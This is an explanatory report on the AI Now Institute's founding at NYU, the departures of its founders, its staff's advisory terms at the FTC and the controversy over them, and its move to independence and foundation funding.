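# The AI Now Institute's Separation from New York University and Its Change of Leadership

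## What was AI Now at NYU, and how did its founders leave?

The AI Now Institute is a policy research organisation that studies the social consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) and the industry behind it. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded it at New York University (NYU) in 2017, and it has operated independently since mid-2022. Crawford moved to the University of Southern California (USC) in 2021, and Whittaker became president of the messaging service Signal in 2022. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West now lead the institute.

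These changes were separate events, though they came close together. Crawford had started at USC more than a year before AI Now became independent, and Whittaker was still its faculty director when she went to work for the US government in November 2021.

### From a White House symposium to a university institute

AI Now began as the name of a conference. On 7 July 2016 the White House and NYU's Information Law Institute, a centre at the university's law school, held a free public symposium on the social and economic effects of AI. According to NYU Law's *NYU’s Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium on implications* (2016), Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, and Whittaker, the founder of Google's Open Research Group, served as co-chairs. They limited the discussion to social inequality, health, labour and ethics over the next five to ten years. Crawford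 told the audience that the issue was who would benefit from these systems, who would decide how they work and who would face the risks.

Only the evening session was open to the public. The AI Now Institute says that 100 experts spent that day in a closed workshop, having received introductory papers on each of the four subjects. The organisers drew on those discussions for the *AI Now 2016 Report*, which made recommendations for people who build, use or govern AI. The symposium was part of a series of four workshops that the Obama administration convened on the future of AI, so the project had official standing before the institute was founded.

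It also had close ties to the industry. In its *Recap* (2016), Microsoft said it was pleased to have Crawford "represent Microsoft" at the event. The same post lists her as a senior research fellow at the Information Law Institute, so she had a position at NYU more than a year before the university opened an institute for her and Whittaker to run.

For a time the founders called their project the AI Now Initiative. Under that name they held their second symposium, on the state of AI research, policy and law, at the MIT Media Lab (AI Now Institute, *AI Now 2017 Symposium*, 2017). By October 2017 they were calling it an institute. Crawford said in a press release (AI Now Institute, 2017) that they founded it because the world urgently needed more research into what happens when sensitive social institutions adopt AI. Whittaker complained that talk of AI risk tended to focus on the distant future,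 while courts, schools and hospitals were already using systems that had no agreed tests.

NYU celebrated AI Now's official launch on 15 November 2017. NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches* introduces Crawford and Whittaker as the newest faculty members in the Department of Technology, Culture and Society at the Tandon School of Engineering. The institute's other NYU partners included the schools of business, law and education, the Center for Data Science and the Courant Institute of Mathematical Sciences, and Whittaker said six NYU schools supported it. Outside the university, it worked with the American Civil Liberties Union. Its advisory board included a justice of the California Supreme Court, the head of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a former deputy chief technology officer in the Obama administration and a Harvard computer scientist.

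### What the institute produced

AI Now held an annual symposium, but its main product was an annual report with a numbered list of recommendations. The 2017 report made ten. The most far-reaching was that public bodies responsible for criminal justice, health care, welfare and education should immediately stop using "black box" systems, whose workings outsiders cannot examine, and move to systems open to validation, auditing or public review.

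A year later the emphasis had moved towards regulation and the conduct of companies. *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) asked governments to give sector regulators, such as those for health or education, more power to audit AI. It asked companies that sell AI to government to waive trade secrecy, and all technology companies to protect employees who organise, blow the whistle or refuse work on ethical grounds. It also called on consumer protection agencies to apply truth-in-advertising law to AI products. In the United States that task falls largely to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The FTC took on AI Now's leaders as advisers three years after the report.

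The 2018 report had ten authors, and more than 1,000 people registered for that year's symposium. Between annual reports, the institute published a guide to assessing the effects of algorithms in public agencies, a study of lawsuits over government algorithms, and a large map of the labour, data and raw materials behind one Amazon voice assistant. *AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues, 2019) had sixteen authors, including Kak and West, who later took over the institute. They were therefore already part of it while both founders were writing for it.

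The title page of the 2018 report lists Whittaker's other employer as Google Open Research and Crawford's as Microsoft Research. The introduction describes how Google had been building AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon drone surveillance programme, and how technology workers had revolted. Whittaker was therefore publishing criticism of Google from a university post while Google still employed her, an arrangement that lasted about seven more months.

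### What NYU provided

A research institute inside a university is usually not a separate legal entity. The university employs its staff, signs its contracts, and receives and accounts for its grants. The institute operates under the university's tax status and uses its name, which helps with funders, journalists and legislators.

The Ford and Sloan foundations funded AI Now's research through grants to New York University. Ford's *Core support for AI Now Institute's Policy Research Program* (2019) lists a $250,000 grant to the university for work from September 2019 to August 2021. The Sloan Foundation (2019) awarded NYU $1,999,053 for a three-year study of where the datasets behind AI systems come from and how people have used them. The Sloan grant supported work by Crawford, Whittaker and the NYU law professor Jason Schultz, whom Sloan named as the investigator.

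An organisation that leaves its university has to replace all of this. It can use fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity receives and administers money for a project without its own tax-exempt status. Or it can obtain that status itself under section 501(c)(3) of US tax law, which covers charitable and educational non-profits. AI Now obtained its own status at some point. The Ford Foundation's *General support for research on diagnosing the harms of unaccountable and concentrated* (2025), a grant of $367,500, lists the recipient as "AI Now Institute Inc".

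### Crawford's departure

Crawford stopped running AI Now before she left NYU, probably well before. She was still co-director in January 2019. HKW's *Kate Crawford* (2019), a biography from the Berlin arts centre Haus der Kulturen der Welt, lists her as co-founder and co-director of AI Now and a Distinguished Research Professor at NYU. The joint directorship seems to have continued at least into that spring. Falling Walls' *Meredith Whittaker* (2019), a conference biography, lists Whittaker as co-director too and mentions the campaign against Google's AI ethics council, which came to a head around April.

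Crawford probably gave up her role as co-director of AI Now between spring 2019 and October 2020. Liquid Architecture's *Kate Crawford*, a short biography for an event on 2 October 2020, still lists her as a professor at NYU and a researcher at Microsoft, but only as "co-founder" of AI Now. Short biographies leave out jobs for many reasons, so the omission alone would be weak evidence. However, the text closely resembles the one HKW had used, and whoever updated it added a visiting chair at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris and put "Senior" in her Microsoft title. Someone that careful about titles is unlikely to have dropped "co-director" by accident.

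Any announcement AI Now made of this at the time is hard to find. The nearest thing is a post on X by the institute, which survives in an undated, unofficial copy. In it, the institute says that Whittaker "will be leading the Institute" as its newly appointed faculty director, alongside a managing director, Mariah Peebles. The institute doesn't mention Crawford or explain why one director was replacing two.

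In March 2021, the University of Southern California's Annenberg school of communication and journalism announced that Crawford would become a research professor of communication and science and technology studies. Yale University Press published her book *Atlas of AI* shortly afterward. Neither Crawford nor the school gave a reason for her leaving New York University.

Crawford continued to work for Microsoft after the move. USC listed her as a senior principal researcher at Microsoft Research New York, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Kate Crawford*, which dates from 2025 or later, still includes that post. The biography on her own website in November 2026 does not mention it. There she describes herself as a professor at USC and the leader of Knowing Machines, a research group that investigates how AI systems are trained, a subject close to the one Sloan had paid NYU to study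 in 2019.

She has no visible role at AI Now today. According to *AI Now Institute*, a profile on InfluenceWatch, a website that tracks advocacy groups, she was no longer part of the organisation by June 2024. The profile is unreliable on some points (it says AI Now started in 2007), but AI Now's own list of staff and advisers in November 2026 also omits her.

### Whittaker's path from Google to Signal

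Whittaker's departure took longer, and it began with a dispute with Google in which AI Now was at stake. She had worked at the company for more than a decade. In 2018 she helped to organise internal protests against Project Maven, and then a walkout by some 20,000 employees over Google's handling of sexual harassment. In April 2019, as Kowitt (2019) reported in *Fortune*, she and a fellow organiser, Claire Stapleton, accused Google of retaliating against them.

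Whittaker's part of the complaint concerned her research. According to the AI Now Institute's *Google walkout organizer leaves company after claims of retaliation*, she wrote that Google had told her she could stay only if she would "abandon" her work on AI ethics and her role at AI Now. Whittaker, one of AI Now's two founders, left in July and from then on no longer worked for a technology company. Daily Maverick's *Google protest leader Meredith Whittaker is leaving the company* (2019) quotes a colleague who described her as a whistleblower and a victim of retaliation.

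Whittaker was at first a Distinguished Research Scientist at NYU. The magazine *Horizon* still gave her that title in an article of 7 September 2020 listed by the AI Now Institute. She later became Minderoo Research Professor and AI Now's faculty director. The Nation's biography, *Meredith Whittaker*, gives both of these later titles beside an article of January 2021, although the magazine may have updated it afterwards. If it did not, she was promoted in the few months before Crawford started at USC. The professorship shares its name with the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy. Social TV's *Minderoo Foundation launches $14 million global ‘Tech Impact Network’* lists an NYU initiative among the five university centres that the foundation set out to establish, but does not name Whittaker or AI Now.

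On 3 November 2021 Whittaker announced that she was joining the FTC as a senior adviser on AI. She kept her position at the institute. Business Insider's *A former Google employee activist who helped organize a huge walkout* (2021), published the next day, describes her as the institute's current faculty director, and a speaker biography on the AnitaB.org website, *Meredith Whittaker*, lists her NYU, AI Now and FTC posts in the present tense.

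Ten months later, on 6 September 2022, Whittaker announced in *A Message from Signal's New President* (meredith-signal, 2022) that she would become Signal's president on 12 September. The position was new, but she had sat on Signal's board since 2020, while she was still at AI Now, and she called the appointment "a happy step on a long continuum, not a dramatic change". She would work on strategy, finances and public communication. She said she took the job because of her long-held commitment to technology that does not depend on surveillance. She did not discuss AI Now or NYU.

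It is less clear when she stopped being faculty director. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's biography *Meredith Whittaker*, which describes her FTC term as recently completed, refers to both NYU posts in the past tense and places them before Signal. This suggests a handover by September 2022. The AI Now Institute's *Meredith Whittaker* describes her as its former faculty director and current chief advisor, and lists a contribution from February 2026. The institute still had her as chief advisor in November 2026. She gave up managing the organisation but kept an advisory role, whereas Crawford appears to have kept none.

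### The founders' posts by date

| Date | Kate Crawford | Meredith Whittaker |
|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | Microsoft researcher and NYU research fellow; co-chairs the symposium | Leads Google's Open Research Group; co-chairs the symposium |
| November 2017 | Launches AI Now as NYU faculty; stays at Microsoft | Launches AI Now as NYU faculty; stays at Google |
| 2019 | Co-director of AI Now (in January) | Co-director of AI Now; leaves Google in July |
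| Autumn 2020 | NYU professor; "co-founder" of AI Now only | NYU research scientist |
| March 2021 | Research professor at USC; stays at Microsoft | Probably faculty director of AI Now by now |
| November 2021 | At USC | Joins the FTC; still faculty director |
| September 2022 | At USC | President of Signal |
| November 2026 | Professor at USC; no listed role at AI Now | President of Signal; chief advisor to AI Now |

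## What did AI Now's leaders do at the FTC, and why was it disputed?

In November 2021 three of AI Now's senior staff went to advise the FTC on AI. Lina Khan, who had chaired the agency since June, announced their appointments on 19 November along with those of two professors, Olivier Sylvain of Fordham University and John Kwoka of Northeastern University. Within a year the FTC's inspector general had criticised how the agency took on unpaid advisers, and Republicans in both houses of Congress were asking Khan whether outsiders were making government policy.

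### The appointments

Whittaker became senior adviser on AI to the chair, while Kak and West became senior advisers on AI. According to the FTC, all three came from AI Now, where Whittaker was faculty director, Kak was director of global policy and West was a research scholar. They joined the Office of Policy Planning, which helps the FTC develop long-range policy and advises its staff on cases that raise new legal questions. With Sylvain, they were to work alongside the agency's chief technology officer in an "informal AI Strategy Group". Kwoka had a separate job on merger review.

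The FTC approached the AI Now members first. The AI Now Institute wrote in its 2023 Landscape report that several of its members "were asked to join", and Khan later told senators that her staff had contacted people with known expertise instead of advertising the positions. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Chair Khan Brings on AI Policy Advice From NYU Researchers* (2021) read the hires as a likely sign that the agency would pay more attention to technologies such as facial recognition.

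Few details of their daily work are public. AI Now Institute's biography *Sarah Myers West* mentions competition and consumer protection matters, which cover nearly everything the FTC does. In her reply to senators, Khan said that the agency's unpaid advisers, as a group, wrote memos, helped to plan information sessions for staff, summarised technical research for teams working on cases, and put questions to engineers at the companies concerned. She referred the senators to the enclosed job descriptions for each person's duties.

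On the day of Khan's announcement, AI Now posted a notice headed "AI Now Team Members on Government Detail". A detail is a temporary assignment after which a person normally returns to their home employer, so the institute apparently still considered all three part of its team. The telecoms magazine Capacity reported that Whittaker would be leaving AI Now, but this was probably a mistake, since biographies from the period list her AI Now and FTC posts together.

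It is unclear who ran the institute in the meantime. AI Now's list of past announcements gives the notice's title and date but does not mention an acting director. Mariah Peebles, whom AI Now had earlier introduced as managing director under Whittaker, is the obvious candidate, but she may have left that post by November 2021.

### The legal forms

US federal agencies have more than one arrangement for taking on outsiders without paying them a salary, and the rules on pay and permitted work differ between arrangements.

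Most of the unpaid people in the Office of Policy Planning were experts or consultants. Federal law (5 U.S.C. § 3109) lets agencies appoint them for temporary or intermittent work. The regulations define a consultant as someone who gives advice based on broad knowledge or experience, and an expert as someone with unusual skill who carries out difficult tasks in a particular field. Either can work unpaid if they waive pay in writing beforehand. Federal ethics laws still apply to them, as the FTC explained in its 2022 reply to the senators. They can lead the team on a particular project, but they may not supervise staff, join the chain of command or make final decisions on substantive policy.

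To hire an adviser, an FTC office fills out a form called *Justification and Approval of Employment of Expert/Consultant*, describing the proposed duties and the person's qualifications. Officials then certify that the position is necessary and that no conflict of interest exists. One completed form is for Andrea Matwyshyn, a professor of law and engineering at Penn State who did not come from AI Now. It lists her salary as zero. The director of the Bureau of Consumer Protection signed it on 1 April 2022, and the executive director signed it four weeks later. Her duties included playing "an integral role in the Commission's strategic direction", which is hard to distinguish from making policy.

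A detail is ordinarily the loan of a federal employee from one agency to another. AI Now's staff worked for a university, so they could not have come to the FTC on that kind of detail.

They could have come under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which allows universities, some non-profits and other bodies to lend employees to the government. The Act uses the word "detail" for one type of assignment, so AI Now's notice would be consistent with this. The home employer can keep paying the person's salary, as Senator Ted Cruz pointed out in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Cruz, who did not mention AI Now, objected that donors could use the Act to finance people who shape AI policy, and that agencies do not have to report the assignments to the government's central personnel office.

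Kak and West were almost certainly unpaid experts or consultants. The late 2023 Fox News article *Biden admin agency quietly leaned on Soros and other billionaire-backed groups* quotes changes that the FTC made to their job descriptions in August 2022. The wording matches, nearly phrase for phrase, the revised duties that Khan described when she told the senators about the agency's unpaid experts and consultants.

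Whittaker's legal status is unknown. Khan told the senators that two consultants, Kwoka and the law professor Spencer Waller, had worked as advisers to the chair. Whittaker's title was also adviser to the chair, but she was not one of the two, which suggests that she had some other kind of appointment, perhaps even a paid one. But Khan may have counted her among the technologists, whom other officials supervised. One person in the office was on an assignment under the 1970 Act, but Khan did not identify that person in her breakdown of the numbers.

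### The inspector general's audit

The FTC's inspector general, an internal watchdog who also reports to Congress, examined these arrangements in 2022. The *Audit of the FTC's Unpaid Consultant and Expert Program* (A-22-06), published on 1 August, assessed whether the agency followed federal and internal requirements when hiring and supervising unpaid consultants and experts.

The watchdog reviewed the period from October 2020, so the practice it described began before Khan arrived. According to Bloomberg's *FTC Under Khan Faulted by Watchdog on Hiring Unpaid Experts*, the FTC had brought in 17 unpaid workers since October 2020. It had recruited nine unpaid experts or consultants, and their use had increased under Khan.

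The FTC Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022) summarises two findings. The programme had no comprehensive system of controls, and the FTC chose its unpaid experts and consultants without uniformity or transparency across the agency. Both are criticisms of the FTC's management. The inspector general questioned no spending, and the summary for Congress contains no accusation of misconduct against any adviser.

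The weak controls mattered because the law distinguishes between advising on policy and deciding it. An agency that does not write down clearly what an adviser may do has little to check that person's work against later. The auditors also warned that language in several of the FTC's appointment papers "approaches the proximity of a 'policy' function reserved for federal employees only". Kak's and West's papers may have been among them, but the warning does not include names.

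The inspector general made three recommendations. The FTC should document each adviser's scope of work, with guidance on what is and is not allowed, and explain it to candidates before they start. It should sign an agreement with each adviser that sets out the role and its restrictions. It should also adopt standard procedures for deciding which positions it needs and for recruiting and selecting people. The inspector general has since closed at least the first two recommendations.

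### The senators' questions and Khan's reply

On 18 August 2022, Mike Lee of Utah and seven other Republican senators sent Khan 16 questions. In the letter, which Senator Lee's office (2022) published, they asked for the name, CV, job description and outside affiliations of every unpaid consultant or expert since January 2021. They also asked whether the FTC had advertised the positions, whether the minority-party commissioners had known about them, and whether the advisers had seen confidential information. Some of the questions were loaded, such as why the FTC had ignored its own rules. The senators said that the agency had assigned 14 unpaid consultants to the Office of Policy Planning, and asked why anyone had thought this appropriate.

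Khan replied on 9 September, according to *Beware of Unpaid Consultants In Federal Agencies* (2023), a critical RealClearMarkets article by Paul Steidler of the Lexington Institute, a think tank. She corrected the number first given for the office. Of the 14 unpaid people there, nine were consultants or experts, three were on detail from other federal agencies, one was a Presidential Management Fellow, and one had come under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The senators had therefore overstated the number of outside consultants by more than half.

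Khan described how the FTC handled conflicts of interest among its unpaid consultants and experts. Each one filed a confidential financial disclosure report before starting, received written advice from the FTC's ethics team about potential conflicts and outside work, and attended ethics training every year. They had access to confidential information where their duties required it, but they signed nondisclosure agreements and had to use FTC computers and phones for FTC work.

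She conceded several of the facts behind the senators' complaints. The FTC had not advertised the positions. The other commissioners had no say in the hiring, because a 1950 government reorganisation had given the chair control of most appointments. As far as she knew, nobody at the FTC had consulted the US Office of Government Ethics. She saw no reason to, since the inspector general's concerns were about personnel management, not ethics law.

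Her main defence was that the advisers did not make decisions. The Office of Policy Planning only assists the commission, which sets general policy as a body, and the advisers' managers were federal employees. She said that the advisers' revised job descriptions all barred them from setting agency policy, supervising staff or doing the continuing work of regular employees.

The FTC had revised the descriptions of Kak's and West's duties only in August 2022, the month of both the audit and the senators' letter, when the two had been at the agency for about nine months. The new descriptions show what limits the FTC wanted on its advisers by then, but are weak evidence of what Kak and West had been doing since November 2021. RealClearMarkets emphasizes the revision and quotes earlier descriptions in which one consultant was to "act as a visionary leader on economic issues". But Khan attached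 both the original and revised descriptions to her reply, so the senators could compare them.

House Republicans took up the matter in October. The House Oversight Committee's *Comer, Oversight Republicans Question FTC Over Use of Unpaid Consultants* (2022) announced a letter from James Comer, then the committee's senior Republican, and several colleagues. They asked for documents showing how the FTC kept its advisers out of policymaking and what it would do about the recommendations. Murphy's *Khan defends use of unpaid consultants* (2022) reported in December that Khan had defended the practice to Republican congressmen but had not provided all the documents they wanted about communications with the president.

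A business lobby had also filed a freedom of information request for the advisers' names, three days before the senators wrote. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *FTC Unpaid Consultants Records* (2023) made the FTC's response public in January.

None of this includes an example of an AI Now adviser making a decision that the law reserved for officials, but the FTC had kept such loose records that it could not easily prove that no adviser had done so. The inspector general's criticism of the programme holds whether or not an adviser made such a decision.

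### The question of donors

In late 2023 the criticism turned to AI Now itself. Fox News reported that two more of its staff, Alejandro Calcaño and Varoon Mathur, had advised the FTC. With Whittaker, Kak and West, that made at least five, and everyone then listed on the "team" page of AI Now's website had advised the agency at some point. Mathur had helped write the institute's 2018 report. Fox did not say when he and Calcaño were at the FTC or whether they worked for AI Now immediately beforehand, and Khan had not included them in her 2021 announcement. Some staff may therefore have moved from the FTC to AI Now, rather than the reverse.

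Fox also reported that Kak's and West's duties changed in August 2022. Their original job descriptions were technical and advisory and did not mention enforcement. The revised ones included "supporting Bureau staff on cases and enforcement matters" and giving insights that could lead to enforcement. So the revision that ruled out deciding policy also brought them closer to the FTC's investigations, at least on paper. They may already have been doing this work, in which case the FTC was updating their job descriptions to match.

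The article suggested more broadly that wealthy progressive donors had gained influence over the agency. Several foundations that funded AI Now, including George Soros's Open Society Foundations and the Omidyar Network, also funded other groups whose people had gone to work for Khan. Fox added that AI Now called for stricter rules on biometric data in April 2023, about a month before the FTC adopted a policy statement on biometric information. InfluenceWatch summarises a similar argument from the *Daily Wire*, a conservative news site, that Omidyar-funded groups had used their influence to place staff in the Biden administration's regulatory bodies.

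The shared donors show that Khan recruited from a fairly small circle of people who agreed with her about large technology companies, but not that a donor chose an adviser or told one what to say. According to Khan, her own staff picked the advisers. The timing of the biometrics statement is also poor evidence of donor influence. Facial recognition was already a likely priority when the three arrived in 2021, and Kak had recently done research on biometric regulation, which is presumably one reason the FTC wanted her. She may well have influenced its thinking, and Fox News reported that the FTC publicly credited people from AI Now with helping on at least three publications. But this does not show that their funders were directing the agency.

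The FTC did not pay Kak and West, and it is unclear who did. The word "detail" in AI Now's notice makes it plausible that they remained on AI Now's payroll. If so, its donors were indirectly supporting two government advisers, much as Cruz later complained that other philanthropists were doing through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The financial disclosures that would help settle the question are confidential, and AI Now did not respond to Fox's request for comment.

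### When the terms ended

Whittaker left first, after about ten months at the agency. She reported the end of her FTC term in early September 2022, when she announced her move to Signal. The Internet Governance Forum's biography *Ms. Meredith Whittaker*, which gives her Signal title, describes the term as recently completed.

Kak and West stayed at the FTC until around December 2022. Kak's AI Now Institute biography, *Amba Kak*, says only that she completed her term in 2022, and West's biography gives no date. But the AI Now Institute's Landscape report says that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, appeared "during the last month of our time at the FTC". Their time there therefore ended between that date and about the end of December. Whittaker was already at Signal by then, so "our" most likely refers to Kak and West. No end dates are available for Calcaño and Mathur.

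AI Now has described itself as independent since mid-2022, so Kak and West were still advising the FTC for roughly the first half-year of its independence. Kak may also have been running the institute for part of that time, as InfluenceWatch, citing her LinkedIn page, dates her appointment as co-executive director to September 2022. The same profile says that West had held that title since August 2018, which cannot be right, because the FTC introduced her as a research scholar in 2021. If the date for Kak is correct, she spent about three months leading a policy institute that campaigned for tougher regulation of technology companies while she advised one of their main regulators. This was not necessarily improper, because the FTC allowed its unpaid advisers to hold outside jobs, subject to restrictions that its ethics team set for each person. The FTC has not published the advice it gave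 to Kak.

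## How did AI Now become independent, and what reasons did it give?

AI Now moved from NYU to a fiscal sponsor, the technology non-profit Aspiration, in the first half of 2022. It obtained its own tax-exempt status only in June 2025. In the three years between, it was independent of the university, but another charity still received its grants. AI Now has said very little about why it left, and NYU does not appear to have commented publicly.

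### From NYU to Aspiration

AI Now dates its independence to "mid-2022", but the move had begun by the spring. Ford Foundation's *Core support for the AI Now Institute/Cadence Project Committee’s research* lists a $170,000 grant that Ford approved in April 2022, with a March start date. Ford paid this grant to Aspiration, though it had paid its earlier grants for AI Now to NYU. The institute's leaders, Whittaker, Kak and West, were all advising the FTC at the time.

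Ford does not explain the name "Cadence Project Committee". It may refer to the group that directed AI Now's work inside Aspiration, since sponsored projects often have such a committee.

Early 2022 was a convenient time to leave because AI Now's main general grants at NYU had probably run out by then. Moving an unfinished grant out of a university requires the consent of both the university and the funder. MacArthur Foundation's *New York University*, a list of the foundation's awards to the university, includes $1.5 million in general support for AI Now, awarded in 2017 over four years and three months. If that period began in the year of the award, it ended by about March 2022. Ford's last grant to NYU for the institute had ended in August 2021. The three-year Sloan grant may still have been running, but its named investigator was Schultz, so it did not have to move with AI Now.

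As sponsor, Aspiration also had to make sure AI Now spent the money on charitable purposes. Aspiration offers its projects payroll and benefits, management of grants and contracts, monthly financial reports and dedicated bank accounts. NYU would have handled most of this before. Aspiration tailors these services to each project, and it is unclear which ones AI Now used or whether Kak and West were legally Aspiration's employees.

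The arrangement also made AI Now's finances harder to see. US charities file an annual public tax return, Form 990, but a sponsored project normally doesn't file its own, and its income and spending are combined with the sponsor's.

### A separate charity

The Ford Foundation continued to pay Aspiration for AI Now's work. Its *Core support for AI Now Institute/Cadence Project Committee's research* lists $575,000 in two instalments for the period from February 2023 to March 2025.

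The institute then became a separate legal entity. Holdings' *Ai Now Institute Inc*, an entry in an online directory of non-profits, dates its tax-exemption ruling to June 2025 and classifies it as a public charity. The directory is a third-party source, but the Ford Foundation's grants are consistent with that date. In February 2025 the foundation approved another grant to Aspiration for AI Now, to run until January 2027, but it now lists the total as $0. Nine months after approving that grant, it made its first known grant directly to AI Now Institute Inc. Most likely, Ford redirected its support once the new corporation could accept it.

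The changeover took some time. In November 2025, the month of Ford's direct grant, the AI Now Institute's website still described it as "fiscally sponsored by Aspiration". The MacArthur Foundation also listed a one-year, $300,000 grant for AI Now under Aspiration in 2025. The website may have been out of date, or Aspiration may have kept administering older grants while the corporation took new ones.

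The AI Now Institute later announced a board of directors consisting of Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology; Karen Hao, a journalist who covers the AI industry; and Veena Dubal, a law professor who studies platform work. It probably did so in a notice headed "AI Now Team Updates", which it dates to 27 February 2026. A charity's directors are legally responsible for it, which includes approving its budget and appointing and supervising its executives. That responsibility had previously lain with NYU's trustees and then with Aspiration's board.

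AI Now called all three "longstanding advisors and supporters", and Suchman had been its faculty advisor as recently as November 2025. New charities often recruit their first boards from such people, though a board of supporters may be slower to challenge the executives than a board of outsiders. The corporation must have had directors when it applied for tax exemption, but AI Now did not say whether these three had served from the start. By November 2026 the institute had replaced the line about Aspiration on its website with a statement that it was a 501(c)(3) organisation.

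### What AI Now said about the move

The AI Now Institute explains its independence only in a short passage on its website. It writes that it has operated independently since mid-2022 and "does not accept funding from corporate donors", including the technology industry. It describes itself as a policy research institute whose approach is to "identify and capitalize on actionable policy windows", meaning moments when a change in law or regulation is achievable.

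AI Now does not present these as its reasons for leaving NYU. It mentions its independence and its refusal of corporate money in the same sentence, without saying that either led to the other. It is also unclear whether the refusal began in mid-2022. Kak, West and Whittaker do not appear to have explained the departure in any published interview.

AI Now also doesn't accuse NYU of interfering. It states in its funding policy that it lets no funder or affiliated institution, "past or present, corporate, foundation-based, or educational", dictate its research or influence its findings. That would cover NYU, so AI Now's official position is that the university had no such control.

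The word "independent" does not by itself show that AI Now had separated from NYU. MacArthur had already called it an "independent, interdisciplinary research effort based at New York University" when it made its 2017 grant. MacArthur presumably meant that the researchers chose their own questions, since NYU received the money.

### Likely explanations

AI Now did not state a reason for becoming independent, so any explanation has to be inferred from the circumstances. Three explanations are plausible, and all three could be true.

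One explanation is that AI Now wanted to get away from the technology industry's influence on universities. Whittaker (2021), in *The Steep Cost of Capture*, argued that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from data and computing power concentrated in a few companies, rather than from scientific breakthroughs. Academics who want to study modern AI therefore need resources that those companies control, which gives the companies influence over what the public learns about AI. She compared this to the Cold War, when the US military shaped what academics studied and punished those who dissented.

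Whittaker's examples came from universities. *Big Tech control over AI research*, Biometric Update's summary of the essay, lists industry-sponsored doctoral programmes, company offices on campus, and a partnership in which Amazon and the National Science Foundation funded research on fairness. In a passage that the sociologist Antonio Casilli circulated on a mailing list, Whittaker added that technology companies neutralise criticism partly by "funding and elevating their weakest critics", often bodies concerned with AI ethics.

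AI Now's faculty director published this in the November–December 2021 issue of the magazine *Interactions*, about four months before Ford's first grant to Aspiration began. So shortly before the institute left NYU, she believed that industry had compromised universities. But she also wrote that critical researchers were in a "treacherous position" both inside and outside academia, so by her own account leaving would not have solved the problem. In the passages Casilli shared, she instead proposed that researchers acknowledge these pressures openly. AI Now's research also depended less on corporate computing power than work in a technical laboratory would have.

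The institute probably did take corporate money in its early years. InfluenceWatch, citing AI Now's website as it stood in June 2024, lists Microsoft Research and Google's AI laboratory DeepMind among its past funders. InfluenceWatch makes mistakes elsewhere, but the same list includes MacArthur and Sloan, whose own records confirm their grants. No available record from either company confirms the corporate funding, its size or its dates. The 2018 report by Whittaker and colleagues shows only that the two founders had jobs at Google and Microsoft. AI Now could have turned down corporate donations without leaving NYU, but it had to leave to separate itself from the university's other ties to industry.

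The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) was much more open about its reasons. Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team, founded it a year after Google forced her out. In DAIR's 2 December announcement, *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), she described a need for research "free from Big Tech’s pervasive influence" and from systems that reward profit over ethics and people's well-being. Biometric Update reported that DAIR had $3.7 million in initial funding and had joined the sponsored projects programme of another non-profit, Code for Science & Society.

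AI Now adopted a similar structure a few months later, with some of the same funders, including Ford. DAIR's launch had shown that large foundations would pay for critical AI research outside both companies and universities, which may have made leaving NYU look less risky. But Gebru's reasons for founding DAIR are weak evidence of AI Now's reasons for leaving, because she had lost a job at a technology company, while AI Now was leaving a university that had housed it for more than four years.

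AI Now may also have become independent to do policy work. The Ford Foundation's descriptions of its grants shifted toward policy. In 2019 it supported a study of AI's impact on "rights and liberties". By 2023 it was paying for both research on concentrated power in the technology industry and "actionable, scalable policy recommendations". Kak and West had meanwhile spent a year at a regulator, where they could see what kind of advice officials were able to use.

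The advantages of the move would have been practical. A small policy organisation can respond to a bill within days and hire people who would not fit a university's academic posts. The move gave AI Now no obvious new legal right to campaign, because NYU and Aspiration are both charities subject to broadly the same limits on lobbying. AI Now could already do policy work at NYU. It made recommendations to governments from its first year there, and Ford's 2019 grant was for a "Policy Research Program".

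The third explanation is that AI Now was running out of professors. A university institute usually needs a faculty member to take responsibility for it. Crawford had left for USC, and Whittaker, the faculty director, had been at the FTC since November 2021. Kak was a policy director and West a research scholar, so neither was an obvious replacement under university rules. Sloan Foundation's *To study and build a research community around the genesis of data* may reflect the same difficulty some years earlier, since the foundation named Schultz as investigator instead of either founder.

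Whittaker's move to Signal cannot by itself have started the separation, because Ford was already funding AI Now through Aspiration six months before she announced the move. Her absence while she worked at the FTC could have started it, or she may already have told colleagues that she did not intend to return. The vacancy did not force AI Now to leave NYU, because the university could have asked Schultz or another professor to take over.

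The lack of a faculty leader and the end of the large NYU grants best explain why AI Now left when it did. An interest in policy work would explain why it became independent instead of following Crawford to USC or looking for another academic host. Concern about industry influence fits what Whittaker was writing at the time but is harder to connect to the decision.

### Dependence on foundations

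The AI Now Institute gave up corporate money but still relies on donors, and says that its current funding comes from foundations. According to InfluenceWatch, its funders as of June 2024 were Ford, Mozilla, the Open Society Foundations and two organisations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar, Luminate and the Omidyar Network.

Three of the foundations that have supported AI Now publish their individual grants. So does Humanity AI, a pooled fund backed by ten philanthropies, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Omidyar. The table lists the main grants.

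| Year approved | Funder | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | MacArthur Foundation | NYU | $1,500,000 | General support |
| 2017 | Ford Foundation | NYU | $250,000 | A post for civil rights research |
| 2019 | Ford Foundation | NYU | $250,000 | Policy research programme |
| 2019 | Sloan Foundation | NYU | $1,999,053 | Study of AI datasets |
| 2022 | Ford Foundation | Aspiration | $170,000 | Core support |
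| 2023–2024 | Ford Foundation | Aspiration | $575,000 | Core support |
| 2025 | MacArthur Foundation | Aspiration | $300,000 | One-year grant for AI Now |
| 2025 | Ford Foundation | AI Now Institute Inc | $367,500 | General support |
| 2026 | MacArthur Foundation | AI Now | $2,000,000 | National security and AI |
| 2026 | Humanity AI | AI Now | $500,000 | Accountability for AI's effects on labour, climate and government |

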